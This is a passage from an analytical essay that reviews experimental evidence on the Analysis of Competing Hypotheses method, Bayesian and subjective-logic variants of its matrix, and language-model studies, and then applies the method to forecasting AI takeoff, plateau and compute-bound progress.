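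| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of clues | .68 | .17 |

An error of .26 means that a typical probability was 26 percentage points from the right one. The ACH group did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the true effect is as large as the one Mandel and colleagues observed, an experiment with 25 people in each group would detect it only about a third of the time. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from .02 in favour of ACH to .11 against it, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

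ACH also didn't significantly improve how analysts ranked the hypotheses, which a defender could say is all the method promises to do. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was .29 with ACH and .24 without it. Random guessing would have led about six people in each group to the right tribe. Dhami and colleagues also found that 20 of the 25 ACH users ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four. They attribute these ties partly to the five-point scale, and the row of sevens in the table shows how easily ties can occur.

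The difference in the use of base rates was much clearer. ACH has no step for using them, and an analyst rating 12 rows against four columns may not notice that the most important number is outside the matrix. But using base rates doesn't help someone who combines the clues badly. Eight untrained analysts added up each tribe's percentages, or did something similar, when they should have multiplied them. Even without arithmetic mistakes, adding gives Acanda and Conda the same total.

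Both groups did badly. They did better than completely random answers, which would have an average error of .33, but worse than writing 25% for every tribe (about .13) or copying the base rates and ignoring the clues (about .10). The correct probabilities happened to be fairly even, which favors cautious guesses, so the analysts might do better against these simple strategies on another problem. But this problem was unusually easy, because it listed every hypothesis and all the evidence was true and came with exact numbers.

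### Probabilities that add up to more than 1

Much of the error came from giving every tribe too high a probability. The man belongs to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should add up to 1. In the ACH group they added up to 1.77 on average, so the average probability was 44% instead of 25%. The groups' totals did not differ significantly, but totals above or below 1 explained a significantly larger share of the error with ACH (73%) than without it (50%).

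The analysts did much better with two options. Mandel and colleagues also asked for the probability that the man was from a hostile tribe (Acanda or Conda) and the probability that he was from a friendly one (Bango or Dengo). Those two answers added up to .95 in the ACH group and .98 in the other, neither significantly different from 1. Yet the same analysts gave the four individual tribes a much higher total. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. When people consider a possibility by itself, they think of reasons for it and don't take enough probability away from the others. Someone who judges takeoff, plateau and compute-bound progress one at a time is likely to make the same mistake.

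People can give probabilities that don't add up correctly even when they judge only two hypotheses. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, 92% of the Dutch military analysts and cadets who judged pairs of hypotheses made this error. The total was too high for 68% and too low for 24%. Their scores on a test of how readily people question their first answer had no significant relationship with the size of their errors, so choosing reflective people may not solve the problem.

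### Knowing which clues matter

ACH did make analysts much better at judging which clues were useful. Mandel and colleagues asked the analysts to rate each clue's usefulness and compared the ratings with probability gain, which is how much a clue improves the chance of guessing the right tribe. With no clues, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Finding out whether the man is under 40 raises that to 58.5%, but finding out whether he has a job raises it only to 45.5%. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of .68 with probability gain, while the other group's were hardly related to it. The researchers had predicted this, because comparing one clue with every hypothesis helps analysts notice which clues distinguish the hypotheses.

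Surprisingly, judging the clues better didn't make the ACH group more accurate. Among the untrained analysts, those who judged the clues better also tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −.42). Among ACH users the correlation was only −.10. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the rows keeps analysts' attention on the evidence, which they then combine with a crude adding rule. They call this explanation speculative and want someone to repeat the experiment. A replication would be useful because, with 25 people in each group, the two correlations are not significantly different.

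The adding rule can lose information that an analyst has learned. In an example by Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A five marks of −1, for a total of −5. But they disagree about how strong an item must be to get a −2, so B's total is −6 for one of them, −5 for another and −3 for the third. Although they agree about all the evidence, one analyst ranks A above B, one ranks them equal, and one ranks B above A.

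### Rescaling and averaging

Probabilities that add up to more than 1 can be corrected afterwards. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's four numbers with the nearest set that adds up to 1. For .2, .3, .4 and .3, which add up to 1.2, this means subtracting .05 from each to get .15, .25, .35 and .25. The correction reduced the average error across both groups from .23 to .15 and almost eliminated the difference between the groups. It helped ACH users more because their totals had been further from 1.

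Dividing each number by the total is simpler and keeps the ratios between the probabilities the same. It did slightly better here, with an error of .13, though one problem isn't enough to choose between the two methods. Assigning each of the four tribes 25% would have done at least as well. When the researchers randomly shuffled each analyst's rescaled numbers among the tribes, the error rose only to .16. The analysts' numbers were about the right size, but they contained little information about which tribe was more likely.

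Averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error from .23 to .09, or by 61%. Mandel and colleagues caution that averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount, so the improvement is not necessarily due to the wisdom of crowds. Random answers don't favour any tribe, so after rescaling, the average of many is close to 25% for each. That alone cuts their error from .33 to about .13, or by roughly 60%, even though the answers contain no information about the tribes. The analysts' average was more accurate than the random average, but only about as accurate as copying the base rates.

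The order in which the group ranked the tribes is stronger evidence that it knew something. As Mandel and colleagues averaged the answers of more analysts, the ranking moved steadily closer to the correct one, which never happened with random answers. Individual analysts knew a little, and their separate mistakes partly cancelled out. Most of the reduction in error came from the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities had added up properly produced slightly worse results than a plain average did, although it had worked in earlier research on general knowledge questions.

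Any team can try this with little effort. Three people can write down their probabilities separately, each divide their own by the total so they add up to 1, and average the results, whether or not they have filled in a matrix.

### Clues that repeat each other

Averaging people's judgements removes only the errors that differ from person to person, and ACH may encourage errors that people share. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), participants played analysts and judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. As Karvetski and Mandel describe the results, the participants' probabilities broke the rules of probability more after ACH than before it, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's. The average of their answers was also more accurate before ACH than after it, and the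 difference grew as more people were included in the average. This pattern would make sense if ACH pushed people's answers in the same wrong direction.

Two of the clues in the experiment were perfectly correlated, so anyone who knew one learned nothing from the other. ACH users tended to rate them as if they were independent, in effect counting the same evidence twice.

Making the repetition more obvious made the double counting worse. Karvetski and Mandel think that people were copying patterns, entering the same marks again when they saw a row like the one they had just filled in. A matrix cell can't show that its row repeats an earlier one, so the analyst has to merge such rows before rating anything. In AI forecasting, results from two benchmarks that test nearly the same skill would be examples of such rows.

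Karvetski and colleagues also tested a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into small steps, but it didn't improve accuracy or the handling of correlated clues either. Putting probabilities in the cells of an ACH matrix may therefore not be enough to fix ACH.

### Evidence in words

Real evidence seldom comes with percentages, and informants may not tell the truth, so Karvetski and Mandel designed a more realistic test and gave it to 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In each of six cases, participants had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist, using statements from two informants and a background check with a conclusion such as "likely" a street artist. Each informant had a NATO code. The codes in these cases ranged from A1, for a completely reliable source with completely credible information, to F3, for a source whose reliability nobody could judge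 and whose claim was "possibly true".

These cases have no right answer, so the researchers first asked participants what probabilities the words and codes meant to them, then checked whether their later judgements fitted those numbers. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and expects an A1 informant to be right 95% of the time and an F3 informant 55% of the time. If the background check and the F3 informant point to a street artist but the A1 informant points to a gang member, the odds on a street artist are 3 × (55/45) × (5/95), or about 0.19 to 1. The participant should then put the probability of a street artist at about 16%.

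People's answers were far from what their own figures implied. They agreed with Bayes' theorem about which hypothesis was more likely only 65% of the time, even when the researchers counted ties as agreement. They were also much too cautious. After rescaling, their probabilities were an average of 13 points away from 50%, when their own figures implied 33. The probabilities for the two hypotheses again added up to more than 1, and the excess grew from .13 to .21 as the total supporting evidence in a case increased. ACH made no significant difference to any of these results.

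The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair had the same evidence, but with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. The average discrepancy was .22 with ACH and .18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. There was no sign that ACH made people more consistent, although people often defend structured techniques by saying that they at least do that for analysts.

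ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. If someone thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's claim should get equal marks under both hypotheses. On average, users' marks for such claims still favoured the hypothesis the informant had named, by about a third as much as their marks for claims from an informant they considered certain to be right. Participants' estimates of reliability explained only about 5% of the variation in how far their marks favoured one hypothesis.

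The scoring scheme would have limited participants anyway. It copied a widely used ACH program, in which the heaviest minus (−4) counts 8 times as much as the lightest (−0.5). In the example above, the A1 informant should get about 15 times the weight of the F3 informant, measured in logarithms of the likelihood ratio, which can be added across independent pieces of evidence. A participant could get closer to that ratio only by marking the weaker informant as neutral.

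The participants weren't analysts, and their training in ACH consisted of a one-slide overview and instructions as they worked. More practice might have helped them, though some kinds of training seem to work quickly. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught analysts to solve probability problems with tree diagrams that replace percentages with counts of cases. The share of analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it.

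### Whether the results apply to real work

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (Wilcox and Mandel, 2024) found seven articles on six experiments that tested ACH. It concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgements and may do harm, although parts of it might help. It advises intelligence organisations not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel also worked on all three experiments described above, so the same conclusion from a separate team would carry more weight. However, other researchers' experiments on confirmation bias didn't find a clear benefit either.

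Some researchers have reached a different conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a study from 2000 in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had significant advantages. In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques and judged ACH effective, with a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call that judgement unwarranted, because the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper control group and rarely measured accuracy. Coulthart's review came out before any of the accuracy experiments in this section, so it could not take their results into account.

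The main objection to the newer experiments is that the tasks were artificial. Mandel and colleagues answer that real problems are harder in almost every way, and they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. Their answer is convincing for the step of combining evidence, which gets no easier when the evidence is vague, but less convincing for the earlier steps. The tribe problem listed all four hypotheses and all 12 clues, so the analysts couldn't overlook a possibility or fail to look for a crucial fact. If ACH helps people think of hypotheses they would have missed, this experiment couldn't have shown it. Forecasters of AI progress have to decide for themselves what the hypotheses are and which evidence bears on them.

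The experiments also didn't ask anyone to forecast a real event. Mandel and colleagues mention an unreviewed study by Wheaton in which the people without ACH were the most accurate, but they say it gives too little information to interpret. The evidence they cite on real forecasts concerns other methods, so it doesn't show how accurate ACH would have been. Stastny and Lehner found that US analysts trading in a classified prediction market forecast substantially more accurately than conventional analysis did on the same questions. It is unclear why the market's forecasts were more accurate, since conventional reports also combine several people's views through peer review.

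Many people in intelligence respond that an imperfect technique is better than none. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, think that is probably wrong. They want agencies to test methods in rigorous experiments, then try the best ones in daily work, because a method that succeeds in a forecasting tournament might still fail in an office. The tribe experiment lends some support to their doubts about ACH. It gave no reason to assume that using ACH is harmless, though it didn't prove that ACH makes answers worse.

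A better defence of ACH has little to do with accuracy. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an audit trail showing what they considered and how they reached their judgement. None of these experiments measured whether a colleague could use a matrix to find a mistake. Dhami and colleagues came closest, and their results seem to count against ACH. Only 1 of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently, and 9 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Every untrained analyst whose work the researchers could check reached a conclusion that matched it.

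But that covers only the 16 untrained analysts who had used a scoring rule, whereas the researchers could check every ACH user. The nine mismatches are a serious fault in the analysts' reasoning, and the researchers could find them because they could read the matrices.

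## Probability versions of the matrix and the use of language models

Many of the faults in those matrices came from the marks in their cells. Heuer's option of writing a probability in each cell instead fixes those faults in principle, and a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, but it is hard to find probabilities that are good enough to use.

### Replacing marks with likelihoods

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) retells an example by two researchers at the MITRE Corporation. Instruments detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country, and an analyst concludes that the country probably has a nuclear programme. But oil companies use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, so the gas might well be there anyway. An analyst who has to fill in a cell for "krypton, if there is no nuclear programme" is more likely to think of this explanation.

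Suppose the krypton turns up near a new building in the desert, which must be a nuclear plant, a pumping station for an oil pipeline or an army depot. The building also has a large power line, and soldiers guard the gate. With invented figures, the matrix looks like this:

| | Nuclear plant | Pumping station | Army depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | .10 | .60 | .30 |
| Krypton | .80 | .40 | .05 |
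| Power line | .90 | .50 | .10 |
| Soldiers | .90 | .20 | .90 |
| Column multiplied together | .0648 | .0240 | .00135 |
| Posterior | 72% | 27% | 1% |

Each cell holds P(E|H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. As in the tribe problem, the analyst multiplies the values in each column, including the prior, then divides each product by the sum of the products. For the nuclear plant, the product is .80 × .90 × .90 × .10 = .0648. The three products add up to .09015, so the nuclear plant's probability is .0648 / .09015, or 72%.

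The likelihoods themselves don't have to add up to 1 in either direction. Only the priors and posteriors do.

Pope and Jøsang want analysts to think about each item's absence as well as its presence. This takes no extra judgement, because the likelihood of finding no krypton is 1 minus the likelihood of finding it. If the instruments had found none, the likelihoods in the krypton row would be .20, .60 and .95, and the probability of a nuclear plant would be 21%. An analyst can work this out before the instruments arrive, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result never mattered.

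The same calculation can look like an ordinary ACH score. Pick one hypothesis as a yardstick, here the pumping station, and write in each cell the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio against it:

| | Nuclear plant | Army depot |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −0.78 | −0.30 |
| Krypton | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Power line | +0.26 | −0.70 |
| Soldiers | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Total | +0.43 | −1.25 |

A score of +1 multiplies the odds by ten, and +0.30 doubles them. The nuclear plant's total of +0.43 makes it about 2.7 times as probable as the pumping station, which matches the 72% and 27% above. The pumping station scores zero throughout because it is the baseline. A different baseline would shift all the scores in a row by the same amount, so the gaps between hypotheses wouldn't change. Unlike the usual tally, this one includes positive scores, and the +0.65 for the soldiers is the only reason the depot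 isn't further behind.

### Numbers that people can defend

A spreadsheet may give the probability of a nuclear plant as 71.88%, but the inputs are too uncertain to justify the decimals. If the analyst can't say whether soldiers guard 10% or 40% of pumping stations, the answer could be anywhere from 57% to 83%. If the prior for a nuclear plant could also be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range widens to between 38% and 92%. Marks from −2 to +2 rest on the same guesswork, but readers are less likely to mistake them for measurements.

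The remedy is to rerun the calculation with the lowest and highest figures one would defend, and report the range. This also shows which cells deserve more research.

Priors cause the most argument. Pope and Jøsang strongly discourage unequal priors for events that can happen only once, because they worry that an analyst will let a piece of evidence influence the prior and then count it again as a row in the matrix. With equal priors, though, the probability of a nuclear plant rises from 72% to 94%. Equal priors also depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Splitting "army depot" into "fuel depot" and "ammunition depot" would raise the depots' combined prior from a third to a half without any new evidence about the building.

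A simple answer to their worry is to start with equal priors and add a visible row for background knowledge. If pumping stations are six times as common as nuclear plants in the region and twice as common as depots, that row restores the original 72%, and a colleague can see where that figure came from.

Some likelihoods are hard to judge because the evidence may influence the outcome. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who is asked how probable such a warning would be if missiles were on their way may decide that the warning makes missiles more probable. But Kennedy probably meant the warning as a deterrent. For evidence of this kind, Pope and Jøsang find it more natural to ask how probable the missiles are with the warning and without it.

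The answer still has to become a likelihood ratio before it can go into the matrix. Say the analyst would put the probability of missiles at 20% before hearing of the warning and 10% after. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:9, so the ratio is 4/9, and any two cells in that proportion will do, such as .40 and .90. (The Soviet Union sent the missiles anyway.)

### Evidence with a common cause

Multiplying down a column assumes that the items are independent once the hypothesis is given. If the analyst knew that the building was a pumping station, hearing about the power line shouldn't change how probable the soldiers are. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and real evidence often lacks it.

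Suppose a satellite picture now shows watchtowers. The army runs every nuclear plant and every depot, but only one pumping station in eight. At sites the army runs, there is a 90% chance of soldiers at the gate and an independent 90% chance of watchtowers. At other sites, each chance is 10%. The likelihood of soldiers at a pumping station is therefore .125 × .90 + .875 × .10, or .20, as in the matrix. Watchtowers have the same likelihood.

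An analyst who treats soldiers and watchtowers as independent gets .20 × .20 = .04 for the probability of finding both at a pumping station. The correct figure is .125 × .90 × .90 + .875 × .10 × .10 = .11, because the few stations that the army runs usually have both. For a nuclear plant, the figure is .81 either way. Finding both therefore favours a nuclear plant over a pumping station by about 7 to 1, rather than the 20 to 1 implied by independence. The watchtowers raise the probability of a nuclear plant from 72% to 80%, whereas assuming independence would raise it to 91%.

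Treating related signs as independent quickly produces a large error. Even proof that the army runs the building would favour a nuclear plant over a pumping station by only 8 to 1. But multiplying the likelihood ratios for ten signs that the army runs it, as if they were independent, would seem to favour the nuclear plant by more than 3 million to 1.

A Bayesian network represents the link by giving the common cause a place of its own. It is a diagram of boxes and arrows, in which each box is something uncertain. Here an arrow runs from "type of building" to "army in charge", and from there to "soldiers" and "watchtowers". The krypton and the power line get arrows straight from "type of building". Each box comes with a table of its probabilities for every combination of the boxes that point to it, and the probability of any complete set of facts is the product of one entry from each table:

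P(all the facts) = product of P(each fact | the facts that point to it)

In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (2005), Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues show that an ACH matrix is a very simple network, with arrows only from hypotheses to evidence. Their example is the question of whether terrorists will attack oil facilities in the Abadan region of Iran. They start with a matrix of five hypotheses and seven items of evidence, then add intermediate boxes such as the level of threat. They consider the lack of other links in the matrix a particularly serious problem with rumours and deception, where one liar may be behind several reports.

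However, their basic conversion gives every hypothesis its own box, so nothing prevents two rival hypotheses from both being true. A single box with five possible values, one for each hypothesis, would force the probabilities to add up to 1. It would also reduce the number of likelihoods needed for each item from 32, when five yes-or-no boxes point to it, to five.

The numbers Valtorta and colleagues use to start the network are also a good example of false precision. Wherever the matrix has a plus or a minus, they set P(E|H) at 1 divided by the number of items, which is about .14 with seven items. They set the likelihood when the hypothesis is false at .10. A plus and a minus therefore start with the same value, and both count slightly in favour of the hypothesis. With 20 items, P(E|H) would start at .05, and both would count against it. They stress that these are only initial figures for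 the analyst to refine, but software would calculate posteriors from them even if the analyst never did.

Building a network takes training, and an analyst may miss links that a colleague would notice. *BARD* (2020) presents a way for groups to build networks using a Delphi process, in which people answer separately and then revise their answers after seeing other people's. When there are only one or two links, a network is not worth the effort. The analyst can instead fill in the watchtower row assuming the soldiers are already there, which gives .90, .55 and .90, and then multiply as usual.

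None of this shows that people using likelihoods reach better answers. In an experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, a step-by-step Bayesian method failed to improve accuracy, which is discouraging.

### Recording how firm a probability is

A probability of 80% may rest on a thousand cases or on a hunch. Subjective logic, the system that Pope and Jøsang apply to ACH, keeps these apart. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate that determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the probability:

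probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

A belief of .7, disbelief of .1, uncertainty of .2 and base rate of .5 give a probability of 80%. This is equivalent to seeing a statement hold in seven cases and fail in one. Seeing it hold in 799 cases and fail in 199 also gives 80%, but reduces the uncertainty to .002. Software can turn such an opinion into a phrase like "unlikely and very uncertain", which a reader is less likely to mistake for a measurement. It can also calculate the diagnosticity of each item of evidence from the analyst's other judgements, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it separately.

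The way the method combines evidence is less convincing. It forms a separate opinion about the hypothesis from each item, then merges them, in effect by adding up the imagined cases. Two opinions like the one above become 14 cases for and 2 against, or about 83%. Under Bayes' theorem, two independent items that would each raise a probability from 50% to 80% raise it to 94% together, since each multiplies the odds by 4. Adding up cases is right for two samples from the same population but wrong for two different clues about a single event. An analyst could still note beside each likelihood how much evidence supports it, without using the merging rule.

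### Language models as analysts

A language model can read many reports and fill in a long matrix in minutes, a task that can bore a human analyst. It may still have the biases that ACH is supposed to correct.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failing to Falsify* with a version of Wason's number puzzle. They used eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three sizes of Qwen3. They ran the Qwen3 models both with and without written reasoning before each answer, which made eleven set-ups. In each of 80 games, a model saw three numbers that fitted a hidden rule, then alternated between guessing the rule and testing three numbers of its own for up to 45 rounds.

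All eleven made more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it, with 14 to 72 contradicting tests for every 100 that fitted. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and set-ups that made more contradicting tests tended to succeed more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on techniques that help people. In one, they told the model to take a property of its last example and test the opposite. In the other, they asked it to track two rules, the hidden one and its complement. In the six set-ups with written reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the opposites prompt and 57% with the two-rule prompt. In the five set-ups without it, the opposites prompt raised average success from 19% to 25% but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%, so a prompt that helps one model may hurt another.

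Something besides confirmation bias also limited the models' performance. With written reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model ran far fewer contradicting tests but still found more rules than it did without it (41% against 33%).

These models, from 2024 and 2025, are well behind the current ones. The puzzle also measures how a model searches for evidence, as the experiment on law students measured how people search. A model that searches badly could still judge fairly how well a given report fits each hypothesis.

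Generating hypotheses is a different skill, and the models tested in *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) were good at it. The benchmark has 988 cases from fields such as biomedicine, finance and accident investigation. For each case, software removed the conclusions from an expert document and left the facts. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses, and another model compared their answers in pairs, judging each pair twice, once in each order. The hypotheses from three models received higher ratings than those extracted from the expert documents.

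The models also did the task with a library of 12 analytic techniques to choose from, including the scored version of ACH. Access to the library raised one model's rating by 88 points, which on the similar scale used in chess would mean beating its former self about 62% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60 points. Nine of the fifteen models gained and six lost, and the average change was close to zero. Stronger models were no more likely to benefit than weaker ones.

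Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models using the techniques came up with many ideas but dropped most of them before giving a final answer. ACH might encourage this because it works by eliminating hypotheses, but the ratings are for the whole library of techniques, so they don't isolate its effect. The ratings also measure which answer an AI judge preferred, so they don't show which hypothesis was true. Human experts ranked the models in almost the same order, but a second AI judge agreed with the first on only about two thirds of individual comparisons.

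In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a language model to fill in the cells. Their software extracts claims and evidence from documents, and the model marks each item of evidence as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim. Rows that separate the claims appear at the top. The analyst can trace any item to its source, change a mark, or exclude an item to see what changes.

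In one demonstration, the question was whether the United States could close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. The evidence came from five public reports, and much of it didn't help distinguish "can" from "cannot". Facts such as US reliance on China and limited US refining capacity described the existing problem, which was the starting point for both hypotheses. In a likelihood matrix, these facts would have likelihood ratios near 1 and leave the probabilities close to the priors. The most useful result was therefore a list of things to watch, such as whether new processing plants and magnet factories could expand fast enough.

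That result is sensible, and a summary of the five reports could easily have missed it. But the marks are cruder than likelihoods. They allow an item to support both claims, even when the claims are exact opposites and anything that makes one more probable must make the other less probable. Asking the model for P(E|H) in both columns would avoid this. The demonstration also didn't test accuracy, since its designers chose the case and nobody knows the answer yet. A team that wants a model to fill in its matrix could first test the model on problems with known answers, like the one about the four tribes.

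Another of Vink and colleagues' demonstrations shows why an analyst should also check for linked evidence. A researcher asks whether adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing immunotherapy helps patients. The software finds 16 items in favour and 4 against. But 12 of the 16 come from four studies in mice, so they all depend on the same unstated assumption that what works in mice will work in people. In the clinical trial, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received the combination and 36.0% of those who received the immunotherapy alone.

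## Stating takeoff, plateau and compute-bound progress as rival hypotheses

Analysts have to choose the hypotheses that head the matrix's columns before they can fill it in. The problems in the experiments mostly had settled answers. The captured man already belonged to one tribe, and the gun turret on the USS Iowa had already exploded. The pace of AI progress in 2030 isn't settled yet, and it may depend on decisions that nobody has made.

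A future can also pass from one scenario to another. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, includes a story called "Plateau", in which AI companies run short of good data and progress levels off by late 2026. The leading company then gambles on one last enormous training run. In one ending the result disappoints and investors leave, and in the other it succeeds and rapid progress resumes. The two endings share every event up to mid-2027, so every row of a matrix built on evidence from before then would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and an analyst could not use it to choose between them.

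The remedy is to separate diagnosing what drives AI progress now from forecasting future progress. The current driver is a present fact, even if it is hard to see, and ACH is suited to establishing present facts. Each hypothesis should therefore name a driver, the period in which that driver operates, and a measurement that could show the hypothesis is wrong.

The forecast is a second step with its own uncertainty. Suppose a matrix gives a 90% probability that computing power sets the pace today, and a forecaster separately estimates a 20% chance each year that something else takes over. The probability that computing power sets the pace now and for the next three years is then .9 × .8 × .8 × .8, or 46%.

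### How published scenarios are built

Existing scenarios seem ready to use as the columns of an ACH matrix. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios by listing 25 factors that could shape AI and keeping nine that were as causally independent as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times as fast. The answers can combine in 512 ways. With advice from outside experts, the team looked at pairs and triplets of answers, discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

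That is a sensible way to help policymakers test their plans, but the results would make poor columns for two reasons. First, they don't cover every possibility. The Centre left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. If one of the discarded combinations turns out to be correct, the matrix will still rank one of the remaining scenarios first.

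Second, the Centre classed the causes that matter most here, the shortage of data and the supply of chips, as "upstream" factors and left them out of the nine questions. The nine answers could therefore be the same for a world short of data, which is a plateau, and a world short of chips, which is compute-bound.

*AI 2027*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in 2025, takes the opposite approach and tells one detailed story. The detail makes the story easier to check. In its second forecast update of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's speed, and it listed some misses, such as a consolidation of China's AI projects that apparently hadn't happened. But a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has twenty independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is only 12%. Each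 column in the matrix should therefore contain as little as possible beyond the claim being tested.

### The case for takeoff

The same group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a possible takeoff in three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding. It then improves at research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. From then on, AI research needs no people, and each improvement in AI also improves the AIs doing the research.

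Taste matters so much because a company has a limited number of chips. Automated coding lets it set up experiments faster, but it still needs chips to run them, and better taste helps it learn more from each experiment. In the model's fastest runs, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before. In other runs the acceleration fades, and further progress depends on getting more computing power.

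Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, puts the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model gives 43% with his settings. His estimate is higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects may be a good reason to expect rapid progress, but much of their contribution comes from supplying more computing power, so they would also support an acceleration in a compute-bound world.

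The group moved its forecasts earlier in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one.

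METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model is too sensitive to one parameter. METR found that changing the assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the numbers for all of them and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The update also lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit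 from better software.

A date for automated coding is weak evidence for takeoff, since coding could be automated in 2028 whether or not progress then accelerates. Acceleration depends on the strength of a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more research and finds better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, the loop can accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or data if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive when the index had risen by around 16 points. That works out at 9% a point, below that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues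 think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the percentage is rising.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress in algorithms. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. So algorithms would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as they would without the loop, but progress would then stop accelerating.

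Kokotajlo's own estimates suggest that faster coding alone won't push the loop past the threshold. He thinks AI currently doubles programmers' speed and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. The AI Futures Project puts the index's rise at 15 points a year, so the gain doubles every 6.25 points. That makes coding about 5.5% faster per point now, and this figure can't exceed about 11% if the trend holds. Takeoff would then require AI to improve other parts of research too, which fits the importance of taste in the group's model.

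*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that for progress to accelerate, AI must keep learning to do more of the tasks in AI research and keep getting more work out of each chip. If it only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only learns more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. For progress to accelerate without extra chips or people, each doubling of total research effort must produce more than one doubling on both counts.

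The estimate for efficiency is closer to the threshold. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07 doublings per doubling of effort (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). The corresponding figure for the range of tasks is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of takeoff, partly because the data are noisy. The simulations also rest on the assumption that a shortage of chips for experiments or training never slows progress, which is false if the compute-bound hypothesis is right.

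### The case for compute-bound progress

Researchers test ideas about AI by training and running models, which takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting for their turn. But better researchers might need fewer experiments.

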